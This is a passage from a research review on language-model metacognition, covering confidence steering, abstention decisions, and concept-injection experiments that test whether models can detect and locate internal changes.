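Kumaran and colleagues avoided the timing confound by steering Gemma 3 27B just before it answered, when it could still choose any of four options or abstain. Abstention fell from 66.5% under the strongest low-confidence steering to 7.0% under the strongest high-confidence steering. Accuracy on the questions it answered also fell, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

That decline does not show that steering damaged the answers, because the model was answering many more questions. If it kept all the answers it gave under low-confidence steering, it must have been right on about 51% of the questions it added, well above the 25% expected from guessing. We would expect this if the model had been withholding its less certain answers. To test whether steering changes the answers, researchers should compare the model's preferred option on each question with and without steering,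 whether or not it abstains.

Kumaran and colleagues also tried to separate the signal from the policy with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through each measured quantity. They attributed 67% of steering's effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in policy. They measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best option's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. Gemma always gave its most probable response, so it abstained exactly when abstaining was more probable than every option. The confidence measure therefore partly includes the decision it is supposed to explain. The steering direction came from the same comparison between answering and abstaining, so it may reflect willingness to answer as well as confidence.

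Changing the instructions is a cleaner way to change the policy. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer only if its confidence was above a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. Abstention depended about equally on the threshold and on the model's confidence in an earlier run, which they took from its answer-token probabilities. Leaving aside a small adjustment for difficulty, the threshold at which a model with confidence C (in per cent) abstains half the time is

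$$T_{50} \approx 1.80\,C - 97.6$$

At 80% confidence this gives 46%, so GPT-4o was far more cautious than its instructions required. Its abstention rate alone could mislead a researcher into concluding that it had little confidence in its answers. But the experiment does not show that the threshold leaves the signal unchanged, because the earlier run contained no threshold. When the researchers measured confidence in the same run as the decision, it already reflected the instruction.

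In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had eight models answer questions, rate their confidence in each answer, and later decide whether to give the answer to a user or abstain. The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. Answer-token probabilities predicted the two about equally well. In four models that answer without reasoning first, Kumaran removed the part of the ratings that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance.

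In Gemma 4 31B, the decision whether to abstain could largely be read from the model's activity before it received the prompt that offered the choice. A probe on the activity just after the answer predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for a probe of correctness. At the end of the question, before the answer, the AUROC for abstention was only 0.68. Kumaran concludes that the confidence ratings reflect readiness to commit to an answer more than an estimate of whether it is right.

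Mistaken beliefs could produce the same pattern. People who wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia will rate that answer highly and also bet on it. Their ratings predict their bets better than the truth, even though the ratings are sincere estimates of correctness. Similarly, if a model misjudges an answer in the same way when rating it and when deciding whether to give it, its ratings will predict the decision better than they predict correctness. Removing the influence of token probabilities rules out random noise in the ratings as the whole explanation, but it doesn't rule out this shared misjudgement.

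The experiment provides evidence that confidence ratings and decisions to abstain have a common source. Kumaran took the direction that distinguished high from low ratings in Gemma 4 and removed the component it shared with a similar direction for token probabilities. Adding the remainder while the model decided whether to abstain changed how often it did so. Steering towards low confidence had a clear effect, while steering towards high confidence had a smaller one, perhaps because Gemma 4 rarely abstained to begin with. A direction that only selected words for a rating should not have this effect. However, the answer was already in the prompt, so the result doesn't show whether the model also uses the direction to produce answers.

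### Shared directions and training that transfers

Two ICML 2026 workshop papers tested more directly for a common source. *Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* began with directions associated with uncertainty in the model's answer logits on multiple-choice questions. These directions carried over to other question sets, to stated confidence and to decisions to delegate. Steering along them changed how often the model delegated, but ablating them had weaker and more selective effects. The paper concludes that the directions are sufficient to influence delegation but not uniquely necessary.

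Redundancy could weaken the effect of ablation, and extreme steering strengths or normally inactive pathways could increase the effect of steering. These results are therefore better evidence that later layers can respond to these directions than that they normally rely on them.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* studied Llama-3.1-8B before and after training. The pre-trained model's stated confidence already matched the uncertainty of its answers better than chance, and training improved the match. Delegation training, which used only the labels "answer" and "delegate", also improved the match. This training included no confidence ratings, so it must have changed something that both ratings and decisions depend on.

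The paper also reports that interventions on confidence directions changed the ratings while largely preserving accuracy. Accuracy apparently changed slightly, which could not have happened if the interventions had acted only after the answer, so they probably could affect answering. That would make this single dissociation more informative than one with a fixed answer, though it would still need a comparison with matched random directions.

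Confidence training does not always transfer between tasks. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used two tasks. In one, a model gave a numerical confidence rating with its answer, and in the other, it chose which of two questions it was more likely to get right. Training on either task did not improve performance on the other. The tasks may use different signals, or they may share a signal and training may have changed only how the model translates it into a number or a choice. Intervening on the same direction in both tasks would help distinguish these explanations.

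### Measurements that separate the three

A single rating scale cannot show whether an intervention damaged the signal, the report or the policy. Researchers need at least two formats for the report and one decision that does not involve a rating:

| Damage to | Ratings in numbers and in words | Decisions to answer or delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Signal | AUROC falls in both | Delegation is less concentrated on wrong answers |
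| Report | One format gets worse, or both shift in scale | No change |
| Policy | No change | Delegation changes among answers with the same rating |

The model should produce each rating and decision in a separate run. Otherwise it may read its own rating before deciding, and researchers would then mistake a faulty report for a faulty signal. They should also find the direction in one format and test it in another. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* obtained similar results with phrases and with numbers, but applying a direction found with phrases to numerical ratings would be the most informative test.

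Asking the model which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly is a useful additional test because it requires neither a numerical scale nor a threshold for abstaining. If an ablation only made the model more cautious or lowered the confidence numbers it states, the model should still choose the question it is more likely to get right. If the ablation removed the signal, the model's choices should approach chance.

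Researchers would have to start ablating feature F before the model answers. They would first check that the model's preferred answer to each question stays the same, then ask it to express its confidence as a number, a phrase and a comparison, and to decide whether to answer or delegate. If all four responses become less informative while the preferred answers stay the same, a faulty report or policy is an unlikely explanation. F probably then contributes to a signal that several behaviours share, though that signal could still be first-order.

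## Separating detection from identification in reports of internal changes

Researchers can't easily check a model's confidence against its internal state, because they don't know beforehand what that state is. In concept injection, they make a known change to the model's activity and then ask the model about it, so they know what a correct report would be. To give such a report, the model must at least detect that something has changed and identify the change. Several studies from 2026 suggest that models do these two things in different ways.

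### Concept injection

The method comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). To get a vector for "bread", Lindsey recorded a model's activity just before it replied to "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activity for the same request about other words. Lindsey then told the model that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into it and would do so on half of the trials. On injection trials, Lindsey added the vector to the residual stream while asking the model whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

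Injecting a concept worked best about two thirds of the way through the layers of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. The model detected the injection and named the concept on about 20% of trials, with no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed detection before it mentioned the concept, because otherwise it might have inferred the injection from its own odd choice of words.

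Naming the injected concept is weak evidence by itself, since adding a "bread" direction makes the word "bread" more likely whatever the question. Answering "yes" when asked about an internal change is harder to explain this way, because nothing about bread favours that word. Injection might make a model say "yes" to anything, but when Lindsey injected the same vectors during unrelated questions whose answer was "no", "yes" did not become more common.

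Lindsey calls a report introspective if it meets four criteria. It must be accurate and depend causally on the state it describes, and this influence must not pass through text the model has already written. The report must also come from a metacognitive representation, an internal state that represents the first state, rather than from a direct translation of that state into words. Lindsey offers only indirect evidence for the last criterion. The experiment shows that a change inside a model can cause an accurate report of the change. But it contains no dissociation, so by itself it supports none of the four claims about separateness.

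### Detecting a change without knowing what it is

Models often detect an injection but name the wrong concept. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, injected 821 concepts into two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer for detection, Qwen claimed to detect 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Neither named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

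Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detection is content-agnostic, meaning that it gives the model no information about which concept they injected. But naming is also harder than detection, because the model has to choose among hundreds of concepts instead of two answers. A weak trace of the injection might therefore let the model detect it but not name the concept, which would be an example of Shallice's resource artefact. The model's wrong guesses are better evidence that detection is content-agnostic. If the model had partial information about the concept "bread", it should sometimes guess "flour" or "cake", but its guesses were mostly common, concrete words unrelated to the injected concept.

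Two further experiments changed naming more than detection. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the conversation beforehand, as though the model had said it. For injections at layer 35, this raised Qwen's rate of correct naming from 6.1% to 23.8%. The largest gain in detection at any layer was smaller, from 22.7% to 34.1%. In the second, they stopped the injection at the end of the question instead of continuing it during the reply. Detection hardly changed, but Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the middle or later layers. Correct guesses also came later in the reply than wrong ones, so continued injection may have gradually moved the model away from its default guess of "apple".

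The detection rates probably include some bias toward answering "yes". At many layers, Qwen answered "yes" as often when asked about an injection into another model as when asked about its own. At a setting where this bias was low, it still answered that it felt it had hands in 29% of coherent replies, and answered "yes" in 16.3% when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported detecting its own injections more often than it gave either of these answers, so the bias doesn't fully explain the detection rates.

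These results support a selective effect on naming. They don't yet require two mechanisms, because any change in a signal that both tasks share should affect performance on the harder task more. The missing evidence is an intervention that impairs detection more than naming.

### Gates and evidence carriers in Gemma

Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found such an intervention in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62. To measure naming separately, they began the model's reply with a statement that it detected an injected thought and let the model fill in the concept, so the measure didn't depend on whether the model would have claimed detection by itself.

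They then looked for features that affect detection, using transcoders, the tool that Mazzaccara and colleagues had used to study hedging. The pathway they found works by switching off a default:

1. Without an injection, a set of "gate" features is active and pushes the model to answer "No".
2. An injection activates many "evidence carriers", mostly in the layers just after it. Some respond to particular subjects, such as geological terms when the concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and other general features of text.
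3. The evidence carriers suppress the gates.
4. With the gates suppressed, the push towards "No" weakens and the model can answer "Yes".

Macar and colleagues checked the third step on the strongest gate. When they ablated all its evidence carriers during an injection, the gate's activity roughly doubled. No small group of carriers was essential to detection, which seems to depend on many weak contributions. Ablating the 200 strongest features that push directly towards "Yes" barely changed detection.

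The dissociation appeared when they returned 200 gates to the values they have without an injection:

| | Detection | Forced naming |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 39.5% | 57.7% |
| Injection, gates at no-injection values | 10.1% | 46.2% |

Detection fell by about three quarters and naming by a fifth. In Qwen3-235B, ending the injection early had instead reduced naming more than detection. The two results have the form of a double dissociation, but they come from different models and different kinds of intervention, so combining them requires the universality assumption that neuropsychologists make about patients. Macar and colleagues found a different kind of crossover within Gemma alone, where detection was best when they injected in the middle layers, whereas forced naming improved towards the last layers. A single quantity that helps both tasks can't explain this crossover, though it arises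 partly because a late injection pushes the concept word almost directly into the output.

The gate result is weakened by the researchers' choice of features, which were the ones that most strongly favour "No" over "Yes". In forced naming, the affirmative answer is already in the text, so these features have less to influence. Restoring the gates might therefore block the word "yes" rather than the detection behind it. Researchers could test this by asking the model to choose between two arbitrary symbols, one meaning "injection" and the other "no injection", and swapping the meanings between trials.

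The gates do not meet the definition of a separate component. Restoring them lowered forced naming by 11.5 percentage points, so they also affect how the model names concepts. Many of them also respond to text in or just before negative answers in general, so they may be part of the ordinary process by which Gemma produces any negative answer.

There is better evidence that detection and naming are separate processes. The model can name a concept by translating the injected direction into a word, but detection works by suppressing a default. Detection also doesn't behave like a simple push towards "yes". Macar and colleagues took pairs of concepts that the model often detected, and injected the difference between their vectors in both directions. If a single direction favoured "yes", reversing the vector should favour "no", but the model detected both injections in 23.3% of the pairs.

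### Asking where the change is

Individual attention heads made little difference to detection in Gemma 3 27B. They matter more in a task that Zou, Sun and colleagues designed in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (2026). In that task, the model has to report the location of a change, so it must carry information from one token position to another.

Their prompt lists ten words with labels. The researchers either inject a concept vector at one of the ten words or leave the model alone, and the text is the same in both cases. The model has to give the label of the altered position or answer "none". Zou and colleagues take whichever of the 11 answers has the highest logit before the model writes anything. They therefore need no second model to judge the replies, and the model can't draw on its own earlier text. They averaged the results over six settings, with digits, letters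 or number words as labels, in normal or shuffled order:

| Model | Correct position on injected trials | Correct "none" on clean trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.0% | 87.8% |

Guessing among the positions would give 10%. The averages combine settings with very different results. With shuffled digits, for example, Llama correctly answered "none" on only 13% of clean trials. Zou and colleagues also screened each model's English vocabulary and kept the 300 concepts that the model located best. They tested the models on new word lists and on concepts set aside from this pool, so the figures apply only to favourable concepts.

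The researchers then searched for attention heads that affect whether the model reports a position at all. In each model, an automatic search chose 32 heads in the middle layers, 3% to 4% of the total, which they call gate heads. Replacing these heads' outputs on injected trials with outputs from a clean run raised "none" answers from 37.7% to 81.5% in Qwen, from 25.3% to 60.7% in Llama and from 23.8% to 80.7% in Gemma. A second search found 32 heads, about half of them also gate heads, whose outputs from an injected run make a model report a position on clean trials.

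Zou and colleagues looked for attention heads that affect which position the model reports by patching each head separately and measuring the loss of correct answers. One or two heads in a single later layer stood out in each model. These router heads attend to the token just after the altered word. When the researchers forced them to attend to the token just after a different word, Qwen gave that word's label on 63% of trials, Llama on 70% and Gemma on 36%.

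### Crossing the two parts

Ablating the gates and routers separately would leave their roles uncertain. Removing either group makes correct location reports less common, and "none" counts as a wrong location. Suppose both groups carried the same information about the altered position and each contributed to a total. Removing either group would weaken that total, and removing the gates would often produce "none". Different amounts of damage to one signal could then look like damage to two different functions.

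In crossed patching, both parts work but carry conflicting information. Zou and colleagues started from a clean run. They gave the gate heads their outputs from an injection at one position, and the router heads their outputs from an injection at another. If both groups contributed to the choice of position, the answers should be divided between the two. This is how often the models gave each answer:

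| Model | Position from the gates' run | Position from the routers' run | Any other position, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% | 38.0% | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.2% | 37.8% | 4.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 4.9% | 40.1% | 2.0% |

In Qwen and Gemma, most of the remaining answers were "none", while in Llama the eight other positions together were slightly more common than "none". The reported position followed the routers in all three models and in each of the six label settings, although Zou and colleagues had chosen the heads using only one of those settings.

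Crossing shows which information a part of the model supplies, while ablation shows only that the model needs the part for some task. Crossing also avoids some of the problems with ablation, because each group of heads has outputs from a real injection, although the combination never occurs naturally. Researchers could use the same design for feature F by taking the value of F from a question the model is unsure about, and the activity that carries the answer from a question it is sure about. If F carries only confidence, the model should give the second question's answer with the first question's confidence.

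The search for gate heads, the heads that turn reports on, partly favoured this outcome. While searching, Zou and colleagues fixed the routers' attention on the altered word to find heads that affect whether the model reports a position, rather than which position it reports. The experiment therefore shows that the models contain a group of heads with this role, but not that everything involved in detection lacks information about location. Even the chosen heads carried a little location information in Qwen, which named the gates' position more than twice as often as an average other position.

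Gates and routers are also not independent. Zou and colleagues tried all four combinations of clean and injected outputs on clean trials, and recorded how often the model reported any position:

| Outputs from an injected run | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither group | 10.6% | 37.2% | 12.2% |
| Routers only | 14.1% | 42.7% | 9.8% |
| Gates only | 36.2% | 67.7% | 42.7% |
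| Both groups | 50.3% | 73.7% | 61.7% |

If the groups acted independently, the routers' information would add about the same amount whatever the gates were doing. In Gemma, it added nothing with clean gates but 19 percentage points with injected ones. The pattern was weaker in Qwen, and in Llama the two effects were additive. Clean gates could also block most of the routers' effect on injected trials. In Gemma, they led the model to answer "none" 73.7% of the time, even though its routers still had information about a position.

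The gates work like a microphone's mute switch, which doesn't change the words but can block them all. A test for double dissociation would probably miss this arrangement. Turning off the gates impairs both detection and location, because a model that answers "none" doesn't name a position. The double dissociation index of Saha and colleagues would therefore be low, even though the parts for detection and location do different jobs.

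The crossed experiment clearly establishes selective effects on whether the model reports a change and where it says the change occurred. It comes close to establishing separate components, but the routers also influence whether the model reports anything. Replacing only their outputs with clean ones raised Gemma's "none" answers on injected trials from 23.8% to 38.2%. The evidence for separate processes is stronger, since the routers select a position by attending to it and the gates control whether that selection reaches the answer. But both processes are part of reporting a change, and Zou and colleagues did not test whether either is separate from the machinery the model uses for ordinary questions.

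### Access to a state and representation of a state

Singh and colleagues object that none of this need be introspection in a strong sense, for which they set two conditions. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states that nobody could work out from the input alone. The second is second-order computation, meaning that the report is produced by a process that represents the system's own states, for example as "my normal activity has changed". Concept injection meets the first condition by design, because the input text stays the same, but it may fail the second. For example, a program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the length of some activity vector exceeded a threshold. Its reports would be accurate and would depend on an internal state, but no part of the program would represent that state as a state.

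In most injection studies, the model's state is unusual on every injection trial, so "yes" could mean that the model detected an injection or only that it detected something unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials with no injection, in which the prompt began with a long series of statements that the model was obsessed with some concept. Gemma 3 27B called 48.5% of these trials injections, compared with 10.9% of the real injections and none of the ordinary controls. In another version, models could also answer that the researchers had manipulated the prompt. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B classified 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as prompt manipulation.

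The high rate for Gemma may have a simpler cause than the model sensing something odd. The added text tells the model to mention the concept in every response, but the question invites it to name a concept only if it claims an injection. Claiming one is therefore the easiest way to follow the instruction. Both Lindsey and Macar et al. checked for this on real injection trials by letting the model talk about any concept if it detected nothing, and the model still detected injections. Singh et al. could add the same option. This explanation accounts for less in the version with three answers, where the model could name the concept under either kind of manipulation and still confused the two.

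Even if a model can tell injections from prompts, that doesn't show that it monitors its own states. Singh and colleagues point out that a simple detector might recognise some trace that only injections leave, while a genuine monitor might represent the model's state correctly and have no information about what caused it. They therefore ask for a dissociable second-order process. They treat the dissociation as a testable sign of self-representation, not as its definition, because some second-order theories don't require the second-order process to be separable from the first-order one. A dissociation may thus be neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to represent its own states.

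Zou and colleagues reply that anomaly detection can be a form of introspection rather than an alternative to it. Under Lindsey's criteria, detecting a change inside oneself counts as introspective access, provided that the report depends on the change, doesn't rely on earlier text and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They take the gates as evidence on the last condition. If information about the position led straight to a label, supplying that information to the routers should have been enough to produce a report, but it usually wasn't when the gates were clean.

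This reply is reasonable for access in a functional sense, which is all that Lindsey's first three criteria require. It doesn't meet the condition of second-order computation, because an extra step between a signal and an answer need not represent the signal. Suppose a_j measures how far the activity at position j departs from normal in certain directions, and θ is a fixed threshold:

$$\text{answer} = \begin{cases} \text{the } j \text{ with the largest } a_j & \text{if } \max_j a_j > \theta \\ \text{none} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

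The comparison with θ acts as a gate, and the choice of the largest a_j acts as a router. If researchers crossed the two, the answer would follow the router, except that a closed gate would produce "none" whatever the router selected. This mechanism reproduces the main pattern in the crossed experiment using only a threshold and a comparison. Zou and colleagues' result is compatible with self-monitoring, but it is no reason to prefer that explanation to this simple mechanism.

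### How easy the location is to read

Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, published in November, found that information about location is very easy to recover. They altered the activity for one of nine sentences in OLMo 3 32B, a model whose developers released copies from many stages of training. They then compared the model's own answer about which sentence they had altered with a linear probe's answer. Guessing would be right 11% of the time. The injections were strong, at four times the typical length of the model's activity vectors, and Rubin and colleagues applied them at the first layer:

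| Stage of training | Probe | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Finished base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

The probe reached 37.2% before training, when the weights were random, so attention alone evidently carries a trace of the altered sentence to later positions. Because a router could simply read this trace, accurate reports of location are weak evidence that a model can inspect its own processing more broadly. But the early stage of training shows that the trace is not enough, since the model still has to learn to use it in an answer.

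The task in Rubin and colleagues' study always contained an injection and didn't offer "none" as an answer, so it tested whether a model could locate an injection, not whether it could detect one. The base model located injections well without any training as an assistant. Macar and colleagues tested yes-or-no detection in a closely related OLMo model and found that the base version often claimed to detect injections that had not happened. False alarms fell to about zero only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Models may therefore learn to report an injection's location well before they learn to report reliably whether one occurred. However, the two studies used different injections and prompts, so this needs a test in which one model does both tasks at every stage of training.

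### What would count as self-monitoring

Singh and colleagues describe three kinds of evidence that would make self-representation more plausible. A state that represents "my processing is abnormal" should respond to many kinds of abnormality. Other processes in the model should use it, for example to hedge or to correct an answer. And it should track abnormality even when researchers separate abnormality from its usual cue, such as an unusually long activation vector.

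One of Zou and colleagues' controls bears on the first and third of these, with opposite implications for the two. They injected vectors in random directions, with the same length as the concept vectors, and the models reported a position no more often than on clean trials. The length of the added vector therefore can't be the cue. Zou and colleagues take this result as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But if the gates respond only to directions that correspond to concepts, they are also less likely to represent abnormal processing in general.

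The control may also exaggerate the difference, because Zou and colleagues selected the concepts for success but not the random directions. Rubin and colleagues made no such selection. With a less favourable injection layer, their base model answered correctly on 42.8% of trials with concept vectors and 32.6% with random directions, both well above chance. Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1 also detected random vectors, but only when they were much stronger than the concept vectors, and then on 9 of 100 trials.

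Researchers could also record the gates' activity during other disturbances, such as random noise, the removal of a few attention heads or a prompt that produces contradictory recall. If the same gates responded to all of these, and restoring them to their normal values also stopped the model from hedging on answers that the disturbance had spoiled, they would be functioning partly as a monitor. The researchers would also have to restore the gates during ordinary yes-or-no questions. If the model then answered "no" too often, the gates would be part of ordinary answering.
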